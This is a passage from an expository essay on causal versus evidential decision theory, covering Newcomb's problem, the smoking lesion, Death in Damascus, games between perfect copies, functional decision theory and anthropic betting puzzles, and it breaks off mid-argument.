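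and nothing else is left to add. An evidential theorist can therefore use the difference-making rule with these states and take one box. A causal theorist will object that they are the wrong states. The prediction is already fixed, so your choice helps to determine whether it was correct.

### Managing the news

Causal theorists can appeal to dominance, since taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. But dominance is reliable only when the states don't depend on the act, as the student's case shows. Causal theorists say that only causal dependence matters here, and in Newcomb's problem the contents of the box don't causally depend on the choice.

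Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* traces to Nozick a closely related argument about what you would do if you knew more. You would take both boxes if you knew that the million was there, and also if you knew that it wasn't. It seems odd to refuse now what you know you would choose with better information. Schmidtz and Wright make a similar observation about their own preferences. Someone who knows only that one-boxers do far better on average might reasonably take one box, in case the choice has some influence after all, but they themselves would take both if the opaque box became transparent.

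Causal theorists accuse evidential theorists of "managing the news", or choosing acts that are good signs about the world even when those acts do nothing to improve it. Richard Jeffrey, the leading evidential theorist, saw no effective difference between preferring an act and preferring to hear that you had done it, since "you make the news". Gallow replies that the two differ in Newcomb's problem, where leaving money behind is a sign that the world has already given you a lot but makes you poorer than you would otherwise have been.

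The complaint is more persuasive when no predictor is involved. Schmidtz and Wright retell Nozick's story of Joe, who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of the men died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe wants to be an academic, but reasons that if he becomes an athlete, he is less likely to have inherited the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis.

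The smoking example has the same structure. Suppose smoking is harmless, but half the population has a gene that encourages smoking and causes cancer. Of those with the gene, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Then 42% of smokers get cancer but only 18% of non-smokers do. If smoking is worth 5 to you and cancer −100, the outcome sum is 5 in favour of smoking and the probability sum is 24 against it. Yet if you made everybody smoke, or stopped everybody from smoking, 30% of the population would get cancer either way. It's hard to see why someone who knew all this should give up smoking to avoid cancer.

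Many evidential theorists agree that you should smoke here, and say that their theory can explain why. Suppose the gene makes smoking more likely only by causing a craving. You can notice the craving before you decide, and once you have taken it into account, you learn nothing more about your genes from whether you smoke, so the probability sum is zero. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defence, and thought it would lead evidential theorists to take both boxes too.

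This defence works when you know enough about yourself. Gallow gives three reasons why you may not. You may be unable to observe your own beliefs and desires accurately. You may know them without knowing exactly how they will lead you to choose. Or you may decide without much reflection, and so have no noticeable inclination to take into account, though one can still ask whether you chose rationally. Neal blocks the defence by counting a case as a Newcomb problem only if nothing you know about yourself changes how likely the predictor is to be right, given your choice.

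### Why the one-boxers are richer

The usual argument for evidential theory is that its followers end up with more money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. If the purpose of a decision theory is to help you get what you want, this seems to count against causal theory.

Causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality. Nearly all of the two-boxers had an empty opaque box, so the $1,000 they won was the most they could have won. Most of the one-boxers could have won $1,001,000 but took only the $1,000,000 in the opaque box.

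Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare different groups. Among people with the same amount in the opaque box, those who take both boxes are always $1,000 richer. If you compare everyone who takes one box with everyone who takes both, the one-boxers are $979,000 richer. Someone must first decide which comparison measures good decision-making, so the one-boxers' success is not independent evidence for their theory. Sjölander complains that writers on both sides often claim that a theory performs well without saying what performance is. He proposes judging a theory by how people would fare if an intervention, such as education, made a whole population follow it. This standard is definite, but a causal theorist can reply that the question was about one person's choice after the boxes had been filled.

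Neal thinks the dispute has lasted because people imagine an almost infallible predictor without asking how the prediction works. He argues that nearly perfect predictions would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, where anything that does the same processing has the same experiences, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell they were in a simulation. You might therefore be the simulated person, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to put the million in it. Neal concludes that a causal theorist should take one box if the predictor simulates you, and both if it relies on ordinary statistics.

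This is a good explanation of why one-boxing becomes more tempting as the predictor improves. It doesn't reconcile causal and evidential decision theory, though, because they still imply opposite choices when the predictor is right 60% of the time and simulates nobody.

### When the difference you make depends on your choice

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in every state, so under causal theory it is the better choice whatever probabilities you assign to the states. In other cases the probabilities do matter, and then causal theory has a difficulty of its own.

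Gallow's example is a version of Death in Damascus. You must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. If you go to the other city, you live, which is worth 10. There is a 90% chance that Death is in Damascus if you go there, but only a 60% chance that he is in Aleppo if you go there.

The evidential calculation is simple. Aleppo gives you a 40% chance of survival and Damascus a 10% chance, so Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 1. For a causal theorist the answer depends on where you think Death is now, which depends in turn on where you think you will go. If $p$ is your probability of going to Aleppo, then

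$$U(\text{Aleppo})-U(\text{Damascus})=8-10p$$

When $p$ is below 80%, Aleppo is better. But as you become confident that you are going to Aleppo, $p$ rises above 80% and Damascus becomes better. If you then decide on Damascus, $p$ falls and Aleppo is better again. Gallow finds it especially disturbing that you could have predicted all this before you started.

He proposes to keep the outcome sum and calculate it once from the point of view of each act. If you go to Aleppo, you should expect that Damascus would have been better by 2. If you go to Damascus, you should expect that Aleppo would have been better by 8. Going to Aleppo is the smaller mistake, so you should go there. The same method implies that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because you would expect to gain $1,000 by taking both and to lose $1,000 by taking one.

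Gallow's theory is in effect a more careful difference-making rule. You ignore the evidence your choice gives about how good the world already is, but count the evidence it gives about how much difference the choice makes. One drawback is that with three or more acts, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, which Gallow has to break by dropping the weakest comparisons. Another, which he accepts, is that in unusual cases the theory favours an act that does less good than some alternative in every state.

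### When the best act influences nothing

Most of the argument between the two theories is about predictors and hidden common causes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes it is Better to do Nothing*, argues that evidential theory also fails in everyday cases where it is best to leave something alone.

Suppose your computer freezes about once every three weeks, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. Vassend thinks you should be able to reason that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work next week, while trying to fix it will make that less likely, so you should leave it alone.

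An evidential theorist has to express both of these premises with conditional probabilities. The first is then that the probability of a working computer, given that you leave it alone, equals the overall probability of a working computer. The second is that the probability, given that you try to fix it, is lower than the overall probability. But the overall probability is a weighted average of these two conditional probabilities. If one is below the average, the other must be above it, so the premises cannot both be true.

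The contradiction also requires some chance that you will try to fix the computer, an unstated assumption in Vassend's proof. If you were certain to leave it alone, the overall probability would equal the probability given that you left it alone, and both premises could be true. The gap is small, because someone who is still deciding is rarely certain what they will do.

Causal theorists don't have this problem, because they can start with a model of the computer that leaves out their own choice. Vassend's formal example is a mechanism that works only when a switch matches a hidden condition, and it usually sets the switch correctly by itself. Doing nothing leaves the model unchanged, but if you set the switch by hand without knowing the condition, you break the connection between the switch and the condition, and the chance of a match falls to about half.

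The obvious reply for an evidential theorist is to give up the first premise. Suppose the computer has a 2/3 chance of working next week if you leave it alone and a 1/3 chance if you try to fix it, and there is a 10% chance that you will try. Its overall chance of working is then about 63%. Leaving it alone raises that to 67% and is still clearly the better act. Vassend accepts that this is consistent, but objects that you can no longer set your overall probability from how often the computer has worked in the past. You would first have to estimate how likely you are to try to fix it.

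That objection doesn't seem very damaging. The computer's record comes from weeks in which you left it alone, so it is natural to use it as the probability given that you leave it alone, which is the number an evidential theorist needs. Vassend does show that evidential theorists cannot express the thought that an act changes nothing in the way he expects, which is to compare the act with an undisturbed world. But to choose between two acts, you only have to compare them with each other. The difference-making rule also compares the acts with each other, so leaving the computer alone can be the best answer, and the choice can matter a great deal, even though leaving it alone has no influence on the computer.

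### If the past settles what you will do

Kment defends causal theory in some cases and evidential theory in others. He starts from a bet invented by Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory. In the bet, you must choose whether to raise your arm. You are certain that determinism is true, which means that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything you do. Your payoff depends on whether they rule out your raising your arm.

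| | They rule out raising your arm | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| You don't | $1 | −$10 |

You cannot influence the past or the laws, and raising your arm is better by $9 in either column, so a standard causal theorist will raise it. But if you raise your arm, the past didn't rule it out, and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, you win $1. The outcome sum is $9 in favour of raising your arm, and the probability sum is $11 against it.

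Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down. He thinks the usual causal calculation goes wrong because it gives weight to winning $10, even though you are certain that this cannot happen. He suggests that you should take as given the facts your decision doesn't affect and ask which act is best given those facts, instead of choosing the act with the best effects. When you evaluate an act, you should also assume that those facts leave it possible.

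It follows that you should use the evidential calculation if you are certain that the unaffected facts determine what you do, and the causal one if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, the value of an act is a weighted average:

$$w\,V(a\mid \text{determined})+(1-w)\,U(a\mid \text{not determined})$$

Here $w$ is your probability that the unaffected facts determine your choice, on the assumption that they leave $a$ possible.

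In Newcomb's problem, this means that a convinced determinist should take one box, and someone convinced that nothing settles the choice in advance should take both. Someone unsure about determinism should usually take one box, because the stakes are so unequal. Suppose you think you are equally likely to choose either way, and the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true. By Kment's formula, you should take one box if you give determinism a probability of more than about 0.2%, and very few people could be confident enough in their freedom from the past to take both.

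The main objection is that Kment's theory makes too much depend on a tiny difference. Suppose you are certain that the past gave one of your two choices a 99.99% chance without settling it, and you think the million is as likely to be there as not. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past settles your choice, the values jump to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kment replies that your relevant beliefs jump too. Under determinism, assuming that the past leaves one-boxing possible is the same as assuming that you take one box, which is strong evidence that the million is there. If the past leaves both choices open, the same assumption is no evidence about the million.

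That explains where the jump comes from, but anyone who finds the jump implausible can doubt Kment's instruction to assume that an act is possible before evaluating it. Causal theorists also have other replies to bets like Ahmed's. Fusco discusses a proof by the philosopher Adam Elga that a causal theorist cannot both bet on a deterministic theory they are confident in and take both boxes when that theory is used to make the prediction. The proof assumes that you give no weight to combinations the theory makes impossible, even when you suppose that you bring an act about, and that you have the same beliefs in both choices. Fusco rejects the second assumption, because the prizes affect what you expect yourself to do, which affects what you should believe about the prediction.

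### The condition for each theory

An evidential theorist can safely drop the cases with equal outcomes when the probability sum is zero. For this to hold whatever the outcomes are worth, every state must be equally probable under both acts:

$$P(s\mid a)=P(s\mid b)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The probability sum can also happen to be zero for particular utilities, for example if $b$ is worth the same in every state whose probability changes. Even when it isn't zero, the rule picks the right act if this sum has the same sign as the outcome sum or is too small to outweigh it.

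For a causal theorist, the condition is that neither act influences which state is true. It doesn't matter whether the acts are evidence about the states, because each state has the weight $P(s)$ for both acts. Kment requires more. He counts a dominance argument as reliable if the states are independent of the acts in this causal sense and each state also keeps the same probability when you assume that the unaffected facts leave $a$ possible, or that they leave $b$ possible.

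Whether you may use the rule therefore depends on the theory and on how you describe the states:

| States | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| The student: whether he passes | No | No |
| The student: how passing depends on studying | Yes | Yes, if choosing to study is no evidence about it |
| Newcomb: what the predictor predicted | Yes | No |
| Newcomb: whether the predictor was right | No | Yes |

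In a secret and simultaneous ballot you cannot influence how others vote, so a causal theorist may always ignore the cases in which your vote changes nothing. An evidential theorist may also ignore these cases when the voter is an ordinary juror. The juror has some evidence about how the others will vote, but she has already taken it into account, and if they decide separately, her own vote gives her no further evidence. If the others think so much like her that her vote is itself evidence of theirs, the evidential theorist's condition for ignoring those cases fails, even though she still has no influence over the others' votes.

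## Two identical copies: how the rule can pick the worst outcome

An ordinary juror learns nothing new about the other votes by casting her own, but if you are playing a game with a perfect copy of yourself, you can infer from your own choice exactly what the copy will choose. In 2008 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described a game for two perfect copies in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*. Each chooses option 1 or option 2 without communicating, and both always receive the same payoff.

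| | The other chooses 1 | The other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You choose 1 | 0 | 2 |
| You choose 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two friends who could talk beforehand would agree to choose differently and collect 2 each. But Schwarz's players are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, their universe is deterministic, and they know all this for certain. Whatever one chooses, the other chooses too, so they will both get 0 or both get 1. It seems obvious that they should choose option 2, which gives them 1 each.

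Suppose you see this and expect your copy to see it as well. You then apply the difference-making rule to your own answer alone:

1. The copy is going to choose option 2.
2. In that case you get 1 by choosing option 2 and 2 by choosing option 1.
3. Your answer therefore makes a difference, and option 1 is the better answer.
4. The copy goes through the same steps and also chooses option 1.
5. You both get 0, the lowest payoff in the table.

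The mistake is in the second step, which compares a match that gives you 1 with a mismatch that would give you 2 but cannot happen. In the other column, where the copy chooses option 1, matching gives you 0 and not matching would give you 2. Your answer makes a difference in both columns, so there is no case to ignore, but both comparisons include an outcome that can't happen.

A juror may think it very unlikely but possible that the other eleven will all vote to convict, so she can work out what would probably be true if they did. Identical copies cannot give different answers, so a copy who asks what is probable given a mismatch has to divide zero by zero. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* uses a similar game to show that which outcomes you can compare depends on what you know. If you know only that the other player will choose A, you can hold that fixed and compare your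 own two answers. If you know only that you will both answer alike, you compare the two joint answers. If you know both, only one outcome is left, so there is nothing to compare. In the five steps above, you know both, but when you consider switching you forget that the two answers must match.

You can see the error by splitting the comparison into an outcome sum and a probability sum. The states are the copy's two choices, and each is certain given that you make the same choice.

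| | Outcome sum | Probability sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 compared with option 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Option 2 compared with option 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 |

The totals agree that option 2 is better by 1. The outcome sums are both negative, so if you look only at them, you will want to switch away from whichever option you are considering. The payoff for a mismatch also cancels out of the total. If it were $M$ instead of 2, the first row would be

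$$(0-M)+(M-1)=-1$$

A prize of a million for choosing differently would make the outcome sum −1,000,000 and leave the total at −1.

### Each option looks worse once you expect to take it

A causal theorist starts from how likely the copy is to choose each option. If $p$ is the probability that the copy chooses option 1, then

$$U(1)-U(2)=2(1-p)-[2p+(1-p)]=1-3p$$

Option 1 is better when $p$ is below one third, and option 2 is better when $p$ is above it. But the copy does whatever you do, so $p$ is also your probability of choosing option 1. This makes the choice unstable, as in Death in Damascus, because leaning towards either option makes the other one better.

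The two options are equally good when $p$ is one third. Each then has a causal expected utility of 4/3, which is more than either copy can get. With those probabilities, both copies get 0 one time in three and 1 otherwise, an average of 2/3.

Schwarz later found that the philosopher Reed Richter had published the puzzle in the 1980s, and he retells Richter's version in *Ah, sh, push it!*. You and another person sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If you both push, you each get 10 euros. If neither of you pushes, you each lose 1,000. If exactly one of you pushes, you each get 100. When the other person is your duplicate, it would be crazy not to push. Yet a causal theorist who is more than about 92.4% confident that the duplicate will push should not push. At that level of confidence, both choices have a causal expected utility of about 17 euros, although the duplicates can get at most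 10 each.

Schwarz tentatively answered that someone who doesn't push must have strange beliefs. He thought it unreasonable to be so confident that your duplicate will push when you are about to do the opposite, even if the choice that follows from that confidence is reasonable. Richter replied in the comments with the example of a pair who have played a thousand times and have both pushed every time, so their confidence is not strange. He argued that if they know they will push again, they have given up causal decision theory as their definition of rational choice.

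Richter has the stronger argument in this exchange, because a record of a thousand pushes is good evidence by any standard. Schwarz replied that a causal theorist cannot be both confident about the choice and fully reflective about it, and he thought this less bad than it sounds. He was more troubled by the balance point, where, under causal theory, it makes no difference which option you finally take.

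Evidential theorists avoid the problem only because the players are certain to match. Schwarz also considers a partner who is not known to be your duplicate but is ideally rational and certain that you are too. Suppose that pushing is the only rational choice. Then you can be sure that your partner will push, so you would get 100 by not pushing and only 10 by pushing. An evidential theorist has to agree, since your not pushing would be evidence that you are irrational, but not evidence about your partner. Knowing that two people are both rational is therefore weaker than knowing that they will do the same thing.

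### Making the advice stable

Richard Jeffrey proposed testing choices like these for ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming your final decision is to take it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions. In Schwarz's game, neither option is ratifiable. Once you have decided on option 2, you expect the copy to have done the same, and you would get more from option 1.

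Another approach is to ask where your deliberation could settle. Gallow gives a simple example in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. Your beliefs about your own choice are in equilibrium if every option you might take has the highest expected utility, calculated from those beliefs. An option is rational if it has a nonzero probability in some equilibrium. The only equilibrium in Schwarz's game gives option 1 a probability of one third and option 2 a probability of two thirds, so both count as rational. In Richter's game, the choice that costs both players 1,000 euros also counts as rational. The theory therefore doesn't help anyone who thinks one of the options is a blunder.

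Gallow's own method of choosing the smaller mistake, which favoured Aleppo, works better here. If you choose option 1, you should expect option 2 would have been better by 2. If you choose option 2, you should expect option 1 would have been better by only 1, so you should choose option 2. In Richter's game, the mistake is 90 if you push and 1,100 if you don't, so you should push.

Gallow calls a theory stable if its verdicts depend only on the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, not on how likely you think you are to choose each act. But he proves that, under some modest assumptions, no stable theory lets you always ignore cases in which two acts have the same outcome, even when your choice has no influence on whether those cases arise.

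One of his proofs is easy to follow with three doors, one of which hides a prize. You get the prize if you choose its door. You cannot influence where it is, but your choice is evidence about it:

| | Prize behind A | Prize behind B | Prize behind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you choose A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| If you choose B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| If you choose C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The three doors are in the same position, because whichever you choose, the prize has a 2/6 chance of being there, a 3/6 chance of being behind the next door, and a 1/6 chance of being behind the one after that. A stable theory must therefore treat A and B as equally good. When you compare A with B by the difference-making rule, you ignore the case where the prize is behind C, since both win nothing there. You can also ignore the option of choosing C, since it can no longer win. If you choose A, the chances are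 now 2/5 for A and 3/5 for B. If you choose B, they are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Door B is more likely to have the prize on either assumption, so B should be better than A, which contradicts the symmetry.

The case you ignored was three times as likely if you chose B as if you chose A, and by ignoring it you lost that information. Standard causal theory avoids the contradiction because its weights don't depend on the act you are evaluating, but its advice then changes as you make up your mind. Even when no copies are involved, you cannot follow the rule and also get stable advice.

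### Why the coins have to differ

If neither option is satisfactory, it is natural to think of tossing a coin. Suppose both players take option 1 on heads and option 2 on tails. If their coins are independent, they choose differently half the time, and their average payoff is

$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 0+\tfrac14\times 1=1.25$$

This is better than the 1 they get by both choosing option 2. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested it but noted that perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe would get the same result from their coin tosses. Both would get heads or both would get tails, so the average would fall to 0.5.

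More generally, if two fair coins land differently with probability $d$, the average payoff is $0.5+1.5d$, so tossing is better than choosing option 2 only when $d$ is more than one third. With independent coins, the copies still both decide to toss, but their answers can differ.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In Schwarz's game, whether you end up with 0 depends on what you expected to begin with. In the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, the same kind of reasoning leads to the worse result whatever you expect. Each player may cooperate or defect and cares only about their own payoff. Yours are:

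| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 in each column, so two causal theorists defect and get 1 each. If they had both cooperated, they would have got 3 each.

Joint defection is the worst outcome in the sense that it is the worse of the two that copies can reach. Cooperating alone has a lower payoff in this table, but a copy can't end up cooperating alone. Compared with cooperating, defecting has an outcome sum of 1 and a probability sum of −3, for a total of −2.

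A small change to the payoffs shows what the difference-making rule contributes. Suppose defecting alone gives you 3 instead of 4. If the copy cooperates, you now get 3 whatever you do, so you ignore that case. If the copy defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so you defect. The copy does the same, and you both get 1. If you had cooperated, the copy would have too, and you would both have got 3, but the rule excluded the case in which the copy cooperates.

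Gallow's comparison of mistakes picked the better option in Schwarz's game, but none of the methods for making advice stable leads to cooperation in the original dilemma. Defecting is ratifiable there, since it still looks best once you have decided on it, and it is the only equilibrium of deliberation. Comparing mistakes also favours defecting, because if you defect you expect to have gained 1 by not cooperating, and if you cooperate you expect to have lost 1 by not defecting. A theory that removes the instability may therefore still leave the copies with the worse outcome.

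### Whether the copy's choice is yours to affect

Causal theorists reply that you can't affect what your copy does in the other room, so you control only whether you get the extra 1. On this view, the copies do badly because each faces a copy who defects, and neither can change that.

In his 2018 post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends this position for a prisoner and her clone who can each confess or stay silent. He thinks it would be insane for her to stay silent, though he admits that in a similar disagreement about blackmail, neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises. He suggests that to get players who cooperate, you should change what they care about, not their decision theory. Suppose each player in the dilemma above cares about the copy's payoff as much as their own. Joint cooperation is then worth 6, joint defection 2, and any mismatch 4. Cooperating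 is better by 2 whatever the copy does, so a causal theorist will cooperate.

Making the copies care about each other works well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help in Schwarz's own game from 2008. The players in that game already receive the same payoff, so caring about each other only doubles every number in the table, and two perfectly unselfish copies can still reason their way to a payoff of 0.

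What would happen if you chose differently is also less clear than it first seems. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, in a deterministic universe, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if you had chosen otherwise, either the laws of nature would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. In 2008, Schwarz imagined a broken law, a "small miracle" in one player's brain that makes that player switch, with no reason for a similar miracle in the other's. The copy then keeps the original choice, so the two choices no longer match. But if you imagine that the past was different before the duplicates existed, and keep them duplicates, the copy switches too, so the causal theorist's verdict depends on imagining the miracle.

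In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that you have a kind of control over an exact copy of yourself, even though you have no causal influence on it. He imagines that you are a deterministic AI system and that your copy is far away but receives identical inputs. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. If you write something on the whiteboard in your room, the same words appear on the copy's whiteboard. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. Carlsmith thinks that taking the thousand is "totally crazy".

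Part of his argument is that the causal calculation compares amounts you shouldn't expect to receive. Suppose you are 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand. By that calculation, sending the million is worth $10,000 to you, because there is a 1% chance that the copy sends one, and taking the thousand is worth $11,000. But you know that you will receive a million if you send one, and a thousand if you don't. Similarly, the players in Schwarz's game can't expect 4/3.

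Carlsmith also considers whether a causal theorist who doesn't know which copy he is would have a reason to leave the thousand. Neal used that kind of uncertainty to argue for taking one box when the predictor simulates you. It does not help here, because each copy cares only about its own money, and whichever copy you are, you get a thousand more by taking the thousand.

The word "control" is the weakest part of Carlsmith's case. If you control the copy, the copy controls you in the same way, and Carlsmith says that each of you is the other's puppet before deciding that neither is. His argument needs only the fact that the copies will match, which leaves two possible outcomes, one of them much better. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that if the copy is going to send the million, you would be a thousand dollars richer for keeping yours. The remaining dispute is whether that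 should influence your choice when you are certain that you will never keep yours while the copy sends the million.

### Considering only what could happen

Schwarz raised this question himself in 2008, asking whether it might be illegitimate to defend a choice by its good chance of leading to a result you are certain will never occur. He suggested that you might consider only the possibilities you believe are open. In his game, the only open possibility in which you choose option 1 is the one in which your copy does too, so option 1 is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 1. The same restriction leads to cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

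Sandgren and Williamson develop a related idea in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020). They argue that deterministic cases give causal theorists no reason to abandon their theory, but do show that some counterfactuals are irrelevant to a decision. Their "selective" causal theory leaves those out, and they hope it still supports taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that it does.

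Under Schwarz's simpler restriction, you should take one box in Newcomb's problem if you are sure that the predictor is right, because the only open possibilities are taking one box and getting a million, or taking both and getting a thousand. Most causal theorists want to avoid this conclusion. Schwarz noticed the parallel and said that his intuition for option 2 was stronger than his intuition for taking one box from a perfect predictor.

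The restriction also makes too much depend on complete certainty. If there is a 0.1% chance that the copy will fail to match you, nothing prevents you any longer from considering a mismatch, and the argument for switching to option 1 returns. Yet the evidential values change only from 0 and 1 to 0.002 and 1.001. If option 2 is the right choice for perfect copies, it is hard to believe that such a small chance of a mismatch makes any difference.

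Another proposal is to change both answers together. In functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, you evaluate an act by supposing that the theory recommends it for the problem you face. Everyone who follows the theory would then do the same in that problem. In Schwarz's game, two copies who follow the theory therefore compare 0 with 1 and choose option 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, they compare 3 with 1 and cooperate.

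Schwarz objects that what a theory implies for a given problem is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it implies any other answer means supposing something mathematically false. If everything that follows mathematically from that supposition would also be true, you can derive anything, including that both copies get a million. He suggests supposing instead that you are the kind of agent who makes this choice, which is at least possible, because some agents do. That seems a better way to express the idea. If you and your copy are certain to be the same kind of agent, changing what kind of agent you are changes both answers, so they still match. A causal theorist will still object that you are not now choosing what kind of agent to be.

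### Whether matching depends on the labels

All of these arguments assume that it is clear what counts as giving the same answer. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* raises a difficulty with this assumption. Superrationality is the principle that players who are sure to reason alike should choose whichever common answer is best for them. Suppose you and an exact copy each choose heads or tails. If you each get 1 for matching and nothing otherwise, you will always get 1. If you each get 1 only for not matching, you will always get nothing, unless you can each flip a separate coin to decide, and then you will win only half the time.

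In standard game theory these are the same game. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the first into the second, and renaming an option is not supposed to change which choice is rational. Yet exact copies always win one version and always lose the other. The post accepts the reasoning in both versions and gives up the expectation that names never matter.

Suppose each player in Schwarz's game has a left button and a right button, secretly wired so that your left button selects option 1 and your copy's left button selects option 2. You both press left or both press right, and either way you each collect 2. You are still perfect copies, and the payoff table hasn't changed. You and your copy make the same physical movements, but whether you select the same option depends on how the buttons are wired.

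The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument for option 2, but it shows that the argument needs more than a payoff table and the statement that the players are copies. It also requires knowing that the same movement selects the same option for both players. We know this in Schwarz's original game because the players' surroundings are duplicates too.

One commenter on the post proposes telling each player whether they are player 1 or player 2. They could then follow a rule such as "player 1 takes option 1 and player 2 takes option 2", and collect 2 each in Schwarz's game. But they would no longer be in identical situations. As the post's author replies, twins who can see their numbers need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either, so there is no longer a guarantee that both will cooperate.

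## Many copies, when being asked is itself evidence

In Schwarz's game, two copies do as well as they can if each compares only the outcomes in which both answer alike. That isn't enough when an experimenter questions only some of the copies, because being asked gives a copy evidence. Twenty copies can all interpret this evidence correctly, remember that they will answer alike, and still accept a bet that loses money on average.

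Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known case in 2009. While you are asleep, an experimenter turns you into twenty copies, each in a separate room. The colours of the rooms depend on a coin toss (in the original, on a binary digit of π that you have never looked up). You wake up in a green room. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a deal. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each in a red room loses $3. Otherwise nobody gains or loses money. You care equally about all twenty copies.

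| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Copies in red rooms | 2 | 18 |
| Total if the answer is yes | 18 − 6 = $12 | 2 − 54 = −$52 |

If you plan your answer before the toss, a policy of saying yes in green rooms is worth

$$0.5\times 12-0.5\times 52=-20$$

and a policy of saying no is worth nothing, so you should plan to say no. But a copy is nine times as likely to wake up in a green room after heads as after tails. When you see green, the probability of heads rises to 90%, and a yes from every green room is now worth

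$$0.9\times 12-0.1\times 52=5.60$$

Every copy in a green room can do this calculation. If they all act on it, they lose $20 on average.

The calculation already assumes that the copies answer alike, so an evidential theorist who updates on the colour of the room will say yes. The problem also doesn't depend on the money going to copies of you. In another of Yudkowsky's versions, you care only about how many paperclips there are, and a unanimous yes creates one after heads and destroys three after tails. The expected value of saying yes is −1 paperclip before the toss and +0.6 when you find yourself in a green room.

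Yudkowsky took this as an argument against updating on self-locating evidence, meaning evidence about who, where or when you are. If the copies still put the probability of heads at 50% after seeing green, they would keep to their plan.

### The same bet with ordinary people

A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that the problem doesn't need copies. Radford Neal describes this version in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023). One urn contains 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and another contains 2 green and 18 red. A coin toss picks the urn, and each of twenty people takes a ball from it without showing it to the others. Those with green balls then decide whether to accept the bet. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the group shares the total equally. The group can discuss the bet before drawing but not after.

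The expected values are again −20 before the draw and 5.60 for someone holding a green ball. But here the ball is ordinary evidence about the urn, and people would normally update on it without hesitation. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023) points out that if the conflict were a good reason for copies to ignore the colour of their rooms, it would be an equally good reason for these people to ignore the colour of their balls. Giving up ordinary evidence is too much to accept, so the mistake is probably not in the 90%.

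Psy-Kosh also devised a version for ten people who want to raise money for charity. If a coin lands heads, the experimenter picks one of them at random to be a decider. If it lands tails, nine of them are deciders. Deciders learn that they are deciders but not how many others there are, and each says "yea" or "nay".

| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
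| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of yea is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $550, and a policy of nay is worth $700. When you learn that you are a decider, the probability of tails rises to 90%. A unanimous yea then seems to be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $910, more than the $700 for nay.

The figures of $550 and $910 are consistent. Someone who isn't a decider should think heads 90% likely and expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $190 from a policy of yea. You are as likely to be a non-decider as a decider, and the average of $190 and $910 is $550. Similarly, people with red balls should expect a unanimous yes to lose $45.60, and the average of that loss and a gain of $5.60 is a loss of $20. Everyone's estimate is correct, but the experimenter asks only the people whose evidence favours the bet.

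The difference-making rule goes wrong here because it ignores the cases in which you hold a red ball and nobody asks you anything. If the others reason as you do, then in those cases they are following the policy you would have followed with a green ball, and that policy's worst results are mostly in the cases you ignored.

### Three ways for an answer to matter

"Suppose that my answer matters" is ambiguous here. It may mean only that the experimenter asks me, that my answer is decisive given what the others say, or that the experimenter has drawn my answer as the one that counts.

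If it means that the experimenter asks me, it adds no evidence beyond seeing green, so heads is still 90% likely. That isn't enough to decide what to do, because I also need to know what happens if I say no.

Since the bet requires unanimity, your answer is decisive only if everyone else with a green ball says yes. Suppose each of them does so with probability $p$, independently. After heads there are 17 others with green balls, and after tails there is one, so

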